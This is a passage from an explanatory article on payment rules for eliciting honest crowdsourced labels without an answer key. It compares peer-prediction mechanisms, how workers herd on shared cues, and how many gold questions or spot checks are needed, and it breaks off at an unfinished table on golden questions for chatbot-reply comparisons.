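Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a peer-based rule simple enough to explain in full. Participants saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and had to guess which one the experimenters had secretly chosen by coin flip. Before guessing, they could see a ball drawn from the chosen box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Getting the signal therefore took effort, as it does in labelling.

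Each pick was a bet on what other people would pick. A box's price was the percentage of people who would be expected to pick it before anyone had seen a ball. If a box had a price of 60 and 82% of the others picked it, anyone who picked it won 22 pence and anyone who picked the other box lost 22 pence. A participant who drew a yellow ball had reason to think that others would draw yellow too, and so to bet on the box with more yellow balls.

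The experiment's 210 participants each did ten of these tasks. Compared with flat pay, betting on peers made them 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting. Payment for picking the correct box, which a requester without an answer key couldn't offer, made them 23 points more likely to do it. People who saw a ball nearly always picked the box it pointed to, however they were paid. Only about four participants failed a question at the end about the payments.

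Participants could have earned more by herding. If 95% of them had picked the box priced at 60, each of them would have won 35 pence, compared with about 20 for an honest pick that turned out to be correct. (If everyone had picked the same box, they would have won nothing, because the published rules then cancel all bets.) But those who skipped the counting didn't converge on one box. As a group, they picked each box about as often as its price implied.

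Baillon and colleagues note that this matches an equilibrium of their model, in which people without a signal choose at random in those proportions. But the behaviour may not have been strategic, since the flat-pay participants who skipped the counting did much the same. Participants also had little chance to coordinate, because nothing in the procedure told them what others had picked in earlier tasks, and neither of two boxes with fair prices is an obvious favourite.

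A second experiment asked students in the UK about situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing a lift. The price of each answer was the share of people who had given it the previous week. With peer betting, people were about 10 percentage points more likely than those on flat pay to admit having been in a situation at least once. Simply showing the previous week's figures had no significant effect. The bets made little apparent difference to whether people said they had been in a situation at least twice.

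Baillon and colleagues interpret the extra admissions as honesty, which is plausible because people tend to under-report behaviour that others disapprove of. But the true rate is unknown, and the bets could also have given people a reason to answer "true" whatever they had done. In the first week, the prices came from a survey that paid a flat fee. A participant who guessed that people had under-reported in that survey, and that the bets would make them more candid, could have profited by answering "true". This explains the second week less easily, because those prices came from people who had themselves been betting, and admissions were still 8 or 9 points higher than with flat pay.

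### Why the results differ

Lehmann's review, completed in November 2024, covers more than 25 payment rules and judges the evidence that they improve accuracy to be "sparse and generally weak". It advises against using them yet in science, policy or business. Part of the difficulty is that most of the rules are too complicated to explain, so experimenters end up testing a promise that honesty pays instead of the rule itself. Where people did know the rule, the experiments differ in ways that could explain why they herded in one and not in the others:

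| Experiment | Did people know the rule? | Did they see others' answers? | Would a shared answer pay better than honesty? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, version 2 | yes | after every round | yes | 36% of games ended on one answer |
| Faltings and colleagues, matching bonus | yes | no | yes, if all used the hint | no herding on the hint |
| Frank and colleagues | no | no | no | somewhat more honesty |
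| Baillon and colleagues, boxes | yes | no | yes, if just short of unanimous | more effort, no herding |

Repeated feedback is the most likely explanation. In the first version of the trick-or-treat game, the payments and the sweets stayed the same, but herding spread as players saw what the others were claiming. Workers who counted devices or picked boxes also knew that their pay depended on other people's answers, but they did not see those answers and did not converge. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. Gao and colleagues proposed a useful next step, giving players new partners each round. Herding that depends on getting to know particular partners should then become rarer.

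Feedback doesn't always lead to herding, because people learn whatever the rule rewards. In another experiment by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann describes, participants marked which names they recognised on a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honesty was rewarded, but they saw their truth-serum score after each question. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as they went on.

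Herding also depends on whether one shared answer obviously pays best. A third of the players in the first trick-or-treat game claimed M&M's from the opening round, before they had any feedback, presumably because the $1.50 stood out in the table. Herding was slower when both answers paid the same, and rare when unanimity paid badly. In labelling, the most common label can stand out in the same way, and the gummy bear results suggest that it doesn't have to be much more common than the others.

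The role of effort is harder to judge. Peer-based pay helped most where people had to work for their signal, as in the box experiment, and did most harm where the signal was free. But in the box experiment, people who didn't work could only guess, and a guess was worth nothing on average. A worker who answers "harmless" without reading the comment can expect to do better than that. None of these experiments combined a tedious task, a common label and a running record of how often people's answers matched.

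## Can a better payment rule remove the problem?

In the trick-or-treat game, herding became rare once players earned little for unanimous answers. Researchers have designed many payment rules that still use only the workers' reports but make a shared answer less profitable. The better ones remove the simplest form of herding, in which everyone gives the same label to every item. They are much less effective against workers who follow a shared cue that varies from item to item, and several of them pay those workers more than honest ones.

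### Paying for near-unanimity

A requester can compare each worker's answers with those of several others and pay the most when most agree but somebody disagrees. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) credit Jurca and Faltings with a 2009 design that compares three peers and removes the uninformative equilibria in which nobody randomises. The third version of the trick-or-treat game used the same principle.

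A simple set of payments for the pet photographs shows how this can work. The software compares a worker's label with those of three colleagues and pays 1 if exactly two of them gave the same label as the worker, 0.10 if none did, and nothing otherwise. When everyone is honest, a worker who sees a cat earns 0.34 on average by saying "cat" and 0.19 by saying "dog", so honesty is an equilibrium. If everyone always says "cat", they all earn nothing, but a worker who alone switches to "dog" earns 0.10, so always saying "cat" is no longer stable.

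Other uninformative patterns are still equilibria. In a fixed group of four, three workers can always say "cat" while the fourth always says "dog". The three earn 1 each, the fourth earns 0.10, and nobody gains by switching. Everyone tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, and it pays 0.39, slightly more than honesty. Many players in the third version of the trick-or-treat game did something similar. Waggoner and Chen proved that every peer-prediction rule has some uninformative equilibrium in which workers randomise.

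With the same payments, a worker who saw abuse in the project with 10% abusive comments would earn 0.22 by reporting it and 0.31 by saying "harmless". Different payments could correct this, but to set them, the requester would need to know in advance how common abuse is and how often workers misread comments. According to Gao and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings' design requires knowledge of how the signals are distributed.

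### Paying more for rare answers

The peer truth serum needs less advance knowledge. It pays a worker for matching a colleague, but divides the bonus by how common the answer is. As Gao and colleagues write the rule, a worker who reports *r* receives

α + β / *F*(*r*) if the colleague also reports *r*, and α otherwise,

where α and β are positive constants and *F*(*r*) is the share of all reports that are *r*.

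This corrects the problem with rare labels. When 10% of comments are abusive and workers are right 80% of the time, honest workers call 26% of comments abusive. With no fixed payment and β set to 1, a match on "abusive" pays 1/0.26, or 3.85, and a match on "harmless" pays 1/0.74, or 1.35. A worker who sees abuse has only a 38% chance of matching by answering "abusive", but that answer earns 1.48 on average, compared with 0.83 for "harmless".

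The rule works if workers' beliefs are what *Peer Truth Serum* calls "self-predicting", meaning that observing an answer raises a worker's estimate of its probability by a larger proportion than for any other answer. With two labels, it is enough that a worker who sees abuse thinks it more likely than before that a colleague saw it too. They don't have to think it more likely than not, so the dissatisfied diner in the restaurant example could also report honestly.

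If *F* counts the current reports, workers who all answer "harmless" every time earn 1 per comment, less than the 1.17 that honest workers earn. However, the designers intend *F* to be a published record of earlier reports, which takes time to change. While it still shows "abusive" at 26%, workers who all switched to calling everything abusive would earn 3.85 per comment. The published figures would also give them an answer to converge on, much as the $1.50 did in the first trick-or-treat game. *Peer Truth Serum* assumes that workers don't collude and that each takes part only once, conditions that make such a switch less likely.

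### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Multi-task mechanisms use reports on several items to estimate how often two workers would agree by chance. The best-known one comes from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. Its simplest version needs three similar items. Ann and Ben both label the first, and the software also uses Ann's label for the second and Ben's label for the third. Ann's payment is

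*R* = *A* − *B*,

where *A* is 1 if Ann and Ben agree on the first item and 0 otherwise, and *B* is 1 if Ann's label for the second item matches Ben's label for the third and 0 otherwise. The requester multiplies *R* by a constant to set the size of the payments. Neither worker may know which items will count towards *A* and which towards *B*.

Two honest workers labelling the pet photographs agree about the same photograph 68% of the time and about two different photographs 50% of the time, so their average pay is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say "cat", they agree every time, whether the photographs are the same or different, and earn 1 − 1 = 0. If both base their answers on the background, they always agree about the same photograph and agree about different ones half the time, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

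| What the worker does | Others are honest | Others always say "cat" | Others go by the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes by the background | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A worker who always says "cat" earns nothing on average, whatever the others do. Honesty pays better under this rule if any of the workers are honest, whereas under output agreement more than 74% of them had to be. Always saying "cat" is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the first to stop, and a worker who alone started examining the photographs would put in effort for no extra pay. But workers no longer have a financial reason to move to that equilibrium.

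Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honesty is an equilibrium as follows. Any way of turning an observation into one of two labels is a mixture of four strategies: reporting it honestly, swapping the labels, always giving the first label, or always giving the second. If the other workers are honest, these strategies pay 0.18, −0.18, 0 and 0 on the pet photographs. A mixture pays a weighted average of what its parts pay, so no mixture pays more than honesty. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays workers more. Labelling by the background pays more, but it isn't one of the four strategies because their model assumes each worker observes only one thing about an item.

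The rule also makes honesty an equilibrium when one label is rare, but honesty earns less as that label gets rarer. With 10% abuse, honest workers agree 68% of the time and would agree 61.5% of the time by chance, so they earn 0.065 on average. With 1% abuse they earn 0.007. If reading a comment carefully costs a worker 2 cents in effort, the requester has to multiply the payments by 31 cents with 10% abuse and by $2.81 with 1%. Since *R* can be −1, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every payment to avoid charging workers. The requester would then pay an average of about 33 cents per label with 10% abuse and $2.83 with 1%.

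### More than two labels

With more than two labels, subtracting chance agreement can reward workers for blurring distinctions. Shnayder and colleagues analyse this with a table they call the Delta matrix. For each pair of signals *i* and *j*, it contains

Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> = *P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*),

the probability that two workers observe *i* and *j* on the same item, minus the probability that they would do so by chance. Suppose workers sort comments into "fine", "rude" and "abusive", and the matrix is:

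| | Fine | Rude | Abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| **Rude** | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| **Abusive** | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If one worker finds a comment rude, a colleague is more likely than usual to find it abusive. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest workers earn the sum of the diagonal, which is 0.22. If they all also report "rude" for comments they find abusive, they gain the two entries of 0.04 that pair "rude" with "abusive" and earn 0.30, but the requester no longer learns which comments were abusive.

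This probably happens often with ordered labels. The rule always favours honesty if seeing one mark makes each of the other marks less likely for a colleague. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition in the peer assessments used in the learning simulations described earlier. It held for only about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none of those with four or five.

Their alternative, the correlated agreement mechanism, treats two labels as matching whenever their entry in the Delta matrix is positive. The payment is still the score on a shared item minus the score on two different items. In the example, "rude" now counts as a match with "abusive", so honest workers earn the sum of all the positive entries, 0.30. No other strategy can earn more, because a strategy only determines which entries are added up, and honest reporting includes every positive entry and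 no negative ones. Workers who always give the same label earn the sum of whole rows, which is zero.

Honesty may only tie with other strategies, however. Workers who merge "rude" and "abusive" also earn 0.30, so the rule no longer rewards blurring the distinction but doesn't penalise it either. Such ties were possible on roughly half of the 104 course questions. The requester must also know which pairs of labels go together. They can estimate this from the reports, using half of the items to score the other half, but the number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of labels.

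The sum of the positive entries equals a measure of mutual information, or how much one worker's label reveals about another's. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) uses this measure to design payments that withstand a small group of saboteurs. Its strongest results require fewer than one worker in 900 to be a saboteur, so they don't cover a crowd that herds. By a standard theorem, processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about something else. A worker who distorts what they saw can therefore never raise this measure, which is why honesty does so well under these rules. But a worker who labels by the background is reporting a different signal, not distorting what they saw of the animal, and the mutual information between workers may be much higher for that signal.

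### Asking for predictions as well

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) rewards answers that are more common than workers predicted, so it pays no bonus for a unanimous answer that everyone expected. Dasgupta and Ghosh write that workers earn the most in the equilibrium where they answer honestly. But Gao and colleagues note that the theory needs an infinite number of workers, whereas a typical labelling project has three or five per item.

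Later versions work with small groups. Gao and colleagues describe one by Radanovic and Faltings that compares a worker with a single colleague. The worker receives

1 / *b*(*r*) if the colleague gave the same label *r*, plus a score for how well the worker predicted the colleague's label,

where *b*(*r*) is the probability that the colleague had assigned to *r*. The first part resembles the peer truth serum, with the colleague's prediction in place of the published record. On the pet photographs, both honesty and always saying "cat" earn 1 from this part. The second part favours herding, because a colleague who always says "cat" is perfectly predictable. Dasgupta and Ghosh found the same weakness in an earlier version for two labels, where workers who always give one label receive the maximum payment.

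Determinant-based mutual information, another multi-task rule, uses four items that both workers have labelled, split into two pairs. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* describes the score for each pair as the determinant of a small table of the workers' labels. The score is 0 if either worker gives both items the same label. Otherwise, it is 1 if the workers agree on both items and −1 if they disagree on both. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

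The next table shows the average pay on the pet photographs. The units differ between rules, so figures can be compared only within a row. The peer truth serum counts current reports, and the score for predictions is 1 minus the squared error.

| Rule | All honest | All say "cat" | All go by the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Three peers, paying for near-unanimity | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
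| Peer truth serum | 1.36 | 1 | 2 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Radanovic and Faltings, with predictions | 1.78 | 2 | 2 |
| Determinant-based mutual information | 0.03 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the three-peer rule pays workers less for labelling by the background than for labelling honestly, because workers who read the background perfectly always agree with each other. If they misjudged the background 20% of the time, as often as they misjudge the animals, they would earn 0.34, the same as honest workers.

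### Why no such rule can guarantee that honesty pays best

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable for rules that work for any group of three or more workers and need no advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed. They call these rules "universal". One equilibrium "Pareto dominates" another if it pays no worker less and at least one worker more.

Their first theorem concerns universal rules that use only workers' reports. For every such rule, there is some project in which workers have more than one signal available and honesty doesn't Pareto dominate every other equilibrium. The proof has four steps:

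1. Take two kinds of signal, *F* and *F*′, each of which workers would report truthfully in some equilibrium of the rule. Suppose *F* pays every worker at least as much as *F*′ and pays somebody more. (If no two kinds of signal are related in this way, honesty can't Pareto dominate the reporting of a cue, and the theorem already holds.)
2. Construct a project in which *F*′ is the signal the requester wants and *F* is a cue. Make the two independent, so that neither helps a worker to predict the other.
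3. Suppose everyone reports the cue. The software receives exactly the reports it would receive from honest workers in a project where *F* was the wanted signal, so it pays them the same. No worker gains by switching alone, because this wasn't profitable in that other project either.
4. Workers therefore have an equilibrium in which they report the cue and receive the pay for *F*, while honesty brings them only the pay for *F*′.

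Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, *F*′ could be the animals, which pay 0.18, and *F* the backgrounds, which pay 0.50.

The second theorem assumes that observing the wanted signal takes each worker some effort and observing the cue takes none. Then for every universal rule there is a project in which every worker is strictly better off when all of them report the cue. Here *F* and *F*′ can have the same distribution, so reporting either signal pays the same, but only honest workers have to make the effort.

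This second argument applies more broadly than the theorem. Even a requester who knew exactly how the wanted signal was distributed could not distinguish it from a cue with the same distribution. Gao and colleagues leave out Prelec's original rule because it needs infinitely many workers, but the proofs don't depend on the size of the crowd, so swapping the signals would work in an infinite crowd too.

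### How often would a cue pay more than honesty?

Following a cue pays workers more in some projects but not in others. Shnayder and colleagues, who discuss an early version of Gao and colleagues' paper, give a condition under which workers have no reason to prefer a cue. Under correlated agreement, the positive entries of the Delta matrix must add up to more for the wanted signal than for any other signal the workers could use. The wanted signal therefore has to vary between items, and workers have to agree about it.

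For the pet photographs, this sum is 0.18. If workers all answer from a cue that applies to a share *q* of the photographs, and all read it perfectly, they earn 2*q*(1 − *q*). This exceeds 0.18 if the cue applies to between 10% and 90% of the photographs, as many visible features do. In the project with 10% abuse, honest workers earn 0.065, so a cue would only need to apply to more than about 3.4% of comments to pay better. The presence of a swear word would probably qualify. Answering from a cue can therefore most easily pay more than honest work when the label is rare.

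Workers may also disagree about the cue. If each of them judges the background correctly with probability *c*, and light and dark backgrounds are equally common, going by the background earns (2*c* − 1)²/2. Ignoring effort, this is more than honesty earns only if *c* is above 80%, workers' accuracy on the animals themselves. If the effort of examining an animal is equivalent to losing 0.10 in payment, the threshold falls to 70%. Many surface features are easier to judge than the quality the requester cares about, but a vague cue, such as whether an essay "looks professional", might not be.

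Finding a shared cue is a larger obstacle. Shnayder and colleagues mention the colour of an image's top-left pixel and the average number of syllables per word in an essay, and Gao and colleagues point out that workers could apply a fixed formula to any written description of an item. Strangers are unlikely to choose the same pixel or formula. But under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, labelling the pet photographs by their background starts to pay better than honesty when about 26% of the other workers do it. The threshold is the same under output agreement, so the rule doesn't make this kind of herding any harder to start. It does remove the alternative of giving everything the same label, which is much easier for strangers to coordinate on.

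A requester who suspects workers are using a particular cue can correct for it. If the software estimates chance agreement using only photographs with the same kind of background, workers who go by the background agree about different photographs as often as about the same one. They then earn nothing, while honest workers still earn 0.18. The known cue could also be a chatbot's answer. If the cue partly predicts the right answer, this correction lowers honest workers' pay. For example, when essay length predicts quality 75% of the time, comparing only essays of similar length reduces their pay from 0.18 to 0.135.

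The adjustment covers only cues the requester has thought of and can measure. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* gives the first word of an essay as another possible cue and concludes that herding on such cues seems impossible to rule out fully.

### Comparing workers with a classifier

A requester usually has the items as well as the labels. In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen use the items and the other workers' labels to train a classifier, then compare each worker's label with the classifier's prediction. Most items then need only one label, because the prediction replaces a second worker's label.

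The classifier learns from labels that contain mistakes, so the payment has to correct for them. For a worker who reports *r* when the classifier predicts *f*, it is

−[(1 − *e*<sub>*s*</sub>) *l*(*f*, *r*) − *e*<sub>*r*</sub> *l*(*f*, *s*)] / (1 − *e*<sub>*r*</sub> − *e*<sub>*s*</sub>).

Here *s* is the other label, *e*<sub>*r*</sub> and *e*<sub>*s*</sub> are the rates at which workers mislabel items that are truly *r* and *s*, and *l* measures how badly a prediction fits a label. In the simplest case, *l* is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. With an error rate of 20% for both cats and dogs, agreeing with the classifier pays 1/3 and disagreeing costs 4/3. If the classifier is always right, an honest worker earns 0 on average and one who always says "cat" earns −0.50. The requester can add a constant to keep payments positive.

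The software estimates the error rates from how often two workers agree on a small set of repeated items and how often each label appears. This also requires the true proportion of each label. If everyone says "cat", the two estimated error rates add up to 1, which triggers a separate procedure. According to Liu and Chen, their full mechanism has no equilibrium in which all workers use the same uninformative strategy or all swap the labels.

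However, in their model a worker's report can depend only on the label the worker observed, so workers can't follow a cue instead. If they could go by the background, the classifier would probably learn to do the same, since the background is visible in the photographs and easier to recognise than the animal. Suppose it learned the backgrounds perfectly, while a classifier trained on honest labels misjudged 10% of the animals. Workers who went by the background would then earn 0 and honest workers −0.10, before counting effort.

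Knowing the true proportions can help here. If 10% of comments are abusive but every worker labels the 20% that contain swear words as abusive, no pair of error rates fits the figures, and the software can detect that something is wrong. A cue that applied to 10% of comments would go undetected. The method also works only if the classifier does better than guessing, so it is least useful for subtle judgements that existing software can't yet learn.

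### Who decides where the line falls?

Even if workers have no cue to follow, a multi-task rule may change what the labels mean. In the earlier bell-curve example, output agreement made the cutoff for reporting "high" drift until everyone gave the same answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* finds that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this, but usually pulls workers towards one cutoff that the requester can't choose.

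A cutoff τ is now an equilibrium only if *G*(τ) equals *F*(τ), instead of 1/2. Here *G*(τ) is the probability, as judged by a worker whose impression is at the cutoff, that a colleague's impression is at or below τ, and *F*(τ) is the share of all impressions at or below τ. When the cutoff is high, a worker just above it still expects most colleagues to say "low", but "low" is the common answer and so earns little after the subtraction. That worker does better to say "high". Some workers below the cutoff do too, so the cutoff falls.

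With bell curves, the two functions meet only at the middle. In the example, the best reply to any cutoff is one about 27% as high, whereas under output agreement it was twice as high. Suppose the requester wants workers to reserve "abusive" for the worst 10% of comments, and one worker in ten adopts the best reply at each step:

| Steps | Cutoff in use | Share labelled "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 10% |
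| 10 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 39% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 45% |
| 40 | 0.09 | 48% |

These labels would still be informative, because the comments labelled abusive would be worse than the rest. But the requester asked for the worst tenth and would receive the worse half, so a filter trained on the labels would block far too much. This calculation relies on the same strong assumptions as the earlier one.

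Determinant-based mutual information leads to the same cutoff under slightly different conditions. A version of the Bayesian truth serum for small groups also leads there, and does so faster. If the distribution of impressions is lopsided, the cutoff moves towards the longer tail. The requester has some choice of cutoff only if the impressions form at least three well-separated clusters. With three clusters, the cutoff can settle in either of the two gaps between them.

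The paper proposes asking workers for more detail than the requester needs. Workers sort items into four grades and are paid under a version of correlated agreement that also counts neighbouring grades as a match. In the bell-curve example, they settle on cutoffs of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The requester then decides which grades to count as "high", and can pick out roughly the top 30%, 50% or 70% of items, but still couldn't isolate the worst 10% of comments.

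## How much checking against trusted answers is enough?

A requester with some trusted answers can tell whether workers are describing the animal or the background, because workers who describe the background label only half of the animals correctly.

Requesters can get trusted answers from gold questions or from spot checks, in which a trusted evaluator labels an item that workers have also labelled. Gold questions take little effort to reuse but produce no new labels. Spot checks take an evaluator's time, but each one gives the requester a reliable label for an item in the project.

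### From one checked worker to the rest

Della Penna and Reid argue that a small amount of gold data rules out the equilibrium in which everyone reports the prejudice. The requester needs to test only enough workers to start a chain of comparisons, rather than all of them.

Suppose Ann labels 20 gold photographs of pets. She has a 91% chance of getting at least 14 right if she examines them, and a 6% chance if she goes by the background. The requester can then use her labels to assess Ben, who labelled no gold photographs but did label many of the same ordinary ones. If Ann is careful, Ben will agree with her 68% of the time if he is careful too, and 50% of the time if he goes by the background. If Ann goes by the background, Ben will agree with her 50% of the time if he is careful and 100% of the time if he goes by the background too, so agreement is evidence that he isn't careful. Ben's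 labels can then help to classify Carol, and so on.

The chain works only if the workers' items overlap. If no worker already classified has labelled any of the photographs in Carol's batch, the requester learns nothing about her, and everyone who labels that batch can safely herd. Shuffling the photographs among all the workers, rather than giving each team its own batch, would connect nearly everyone. A wrong verdict on Ann can also spread to everyone the requester judges through her.

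Della Penna and Reid conclude that gold data makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for informed workers, their best choice whatever other workers do. But they don't calculate how much gold data this takes, and in their model telling the truth requires no effort. If workers have to examine each item, the threat of a check has to be strong enough to make the effort worthwhile.

### Calculating the share to check

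Gao and colleagues calculate how much checking is enough under a simple payment rule. The requester checks each label with probability *p* and pays for agreement with the trusted answer. Unchecked labels earn a flat payment *W*.

Suppose agreement with the trusted answer pays 1, the trusted answer is always right, and examining a pet photograph takes effort equivalent to losing 0.06 in pay. A worker's average earnings per photograph are then:

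- 0.80*p* + (1 − *p*)*W* − 0.06 for examining the photograph and reporting honestly
- 0.50*p* + (1 − *p*)*W* for going by the background, or for always saying "cat"

The flat payment is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Careful work pays better if 0.30*p* is more than 0.06, so the requester has to check just over 20% of the labels. In general, the minimum share is

*p* = effort cost / (expected check reward for careful work − expected check reward for the best lazy strategy).

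The calculation doesn't involve the other workers at all. Someone who expected everyone else to herd would still do best to examine the photographs.

It may seem wasteful to pay a flat sum for the other 80% of labels when the requester could compare them with each other. Suppose the requester pays for unchecked labels by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, under which workers earn 0.18 per photograph when everyone is honest and 0.50 when everyone goes by the background. For honesty to pay better than herding, the requester needs

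0.80*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.06 > 0.50*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 0.62*p* > 0.38, so the requester has to check more than 61% of the labels.

Even then, herding would still be stable. If everyone else goes by the background, a lone careful worker earns nothing on average for unchecked labels. That worker gains by being careful only if

0.80*p* − 0.06 > 0.50*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*),

or 0.80*p* > 0.56, which requires checks on more than 70% of the labels.

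| Pay for unchecked labels | What the checks achieve | Share to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Careful work pays best, whatever others do | 20% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Honesty pays everyone more than going by the background | 61% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Going by the background is no longer stable | 70% |

Peer comparison increases the amount of checking needed because it rewards herding, and the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of labelling carefully. With checks on 20% of labels and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the rest, workers would earn 0.50 if they all went by the background and only 0.24 if they were all careful. Output agreement would require the same 61% and 70%.

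Gao and colleagues prove that if herding on a cue is an equilibrium and pays at least as well as honesty, before accounting for effort, then adding peer comparison never lowers the share of answers that must be checked. They show that these conditions hold for the payment rules in a dozen papers, assuming that all workers read the cue the same way and that it points to each answer equally often.

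The result depends on the cue and on the size of the peer payments. If workers could herd only by always saying "cat", honesty would pay better than herding under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule even without checks, and checking 20% would be enough to make herding unstable. If the requester cut the peer payments to a tenth, the 61% and 70% would fall to 28% and 31%.

Peer comparison can also reduce the number of checks needed if it starts from people who are checked. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others (2015) that arranges students in a tree. Teaching assistants check the students at the top, which gives them a reason to be careful. The students below are rewarded for matching their peers, so they also have a reason to be careful if those peers are careful. On the pet photographs, a worker would match a careful peer 68% of the time by being careful and 50% otherwise, so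 comparing a third of their labels would be enough to make the effort worthwhile. The drawbacks are that students have to know which layer they are in and that the scheme treats the layers differently.

### What changes the figure

The 20% applies to one set of numbers. The next table varies them while keeping the effort cost at 0.06 and paying a flat sum for unchecked labels:

| Situation | Check reward, careful work | Check reward, best lazy strategy | Share to check |
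|---|---|---|---|
| Pet photographs | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% |
| The evaluator is right only 90% of the time | 0.74 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Agreement pays 10 instead of 1 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 2% |
| Essays, where length is right 75% of the time | 0.80 | 0.75 | not possible |
| Comments, 10% abusive | 0.80 | 0.90 | not possible |
| Comments, 10% abusive, minus chance agreement | 0.11 | 0 | 56% |

Raising the bonus is the easiest way to reduce the number of checks. Gao and colleagues assume that payments cost the requester nothing, which is reasonable for course marks or points on a website. Even if the requester pays money, a bonus of 10 on 2% of labels costs the same on average as a bonus of 1 on 20%. With no cap on the bonus, their formula therefore sets no lower limit on checking.

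This works only under the further assumption that workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average pay and not how much it varies. With checks on 2% of labels, a careful worker who labels 50 photographs has a 36% chance of receiving no check and therefore no bonus. Most people who depend on the income would probably prefer smaller, more regular payments.

Checks are less effective when the cue is partly right. Judging essays by length agrees with the trusted grade almost as often as careful reading does, so even checking every essay wouldn't make careful reading worth an effort of 0.06. The requester would have to raise the bonus to 6 to bring the share of essays that need checking back down to 20%. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, suggest that students may not even need to agree on one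 cue, because combining several superficial features could lead them to similar grades.

Rare labels cause a different problem. When 10% of comments are abusive, always answering "harmless" agrees with the truth more often than careful reading does, so a plain bonus for agreement would reward workers who don't read the comments. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a check reward that works like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule but compares a worker's answers with trusted answers instead of a colleague's, so always answering "harmless" earns nothing on average. The requester can also choose gold questions so that half contain abusive comments, which brings the required share back to 20%.

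In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) give a rule of thumb that sounds much less demanding, but it is for estimating workers' biases when they guess quantities such as prices, so that the requester can correct for those biases. The number of questions with known answers should be roughly the square root of the number each worker answers, or about 32 out of 1,000. The rule doesn't account for whether workers will make an effort. To motivate careful work on the pet photographs with 32 checks per 1,000 labels, the requester would need a bonus of about 6.

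### Spot checks in a university course

Gao and colleagues' simple rule resembles a peer-grading system that two of them had already used. *Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes three years of a computer science course in which about 70 students wrote short essays every week and graded each other's. In the latest version, three students reviewed each essay, and the essay received the median of their grades.

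Students began as "supervised" reviewers, and a teaching assistant marked every review they wrote. Those who did well enough became "independent" and automatically received full marks for each review unless an assistant checked it. The assistants checked a random selection of essays and every essay with a grade of 80% or more, because a lazy reviewer could otherwise give everything a high grade. If they found a poor review, they could go back and mark the same student's earlier reviews, so a single check could put many weeks of marks at risk, which has much the same effect as a larger bonus.

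In 2013, the course added practice essays with answers that four assistants had agreed on. Every student became independent by the end of that term, and all but one stayed independent. The independent students also wrote better reviews than the supervised ones, as far as the assistants could judge. But the system promoted students for writing good reviews, so the difference doesn't show that the threat of checks made anyone more careful. The course never ran a version without checks for comparison, and the 2013 version also had a much more detailed grading guide.

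The system's successor was used in larger classes. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports on four course offerings of 118 to 194 students, each with 11 assignments. Three to five assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per offering. No class can have written more than about 2,100 essays, so the assistants checked more than a fifth of them each time. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown acknowledge that this checking can be very expensive.

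They concentrated on essays with suspiciously high grades, essays whose graders disagreed, and essays graded by supervised students. This finds careless or overgenerous graders efficiently, but herding produces agreement, so a group that gave every essay a middling grade would attract little attention. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown point out that student appeals, checks on high grades, and rewards for consensus don't discourage people from giving every essay a grade close to the average. Random checks do discourage this if there are enough of them.

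Checks that depend on the reported grade can still be useful if the requester designs them to account for the lazy strategies. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) propose such a scheme in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*. It gives students the same incentives as a fixed checking rate, with less checking.

### Golden questions for comparing chatbot replies

Gold questions are harder to write when the task is to choose the better of two chatbot replies, because people can reasonably disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have clear answers and look like the other questions. To find them, they use a reward model, software trained on earlier human preferences to predict which reply people will prefer, and select the questions on which it is most confident.

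They tested the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two replies, and earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they answered both gold questions correctly. The instructions warned them that the test questions looked like the others. For half of the participants this was true. The other half received the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which reply to choose, as attention checks in surveys often do. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven questions:

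| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
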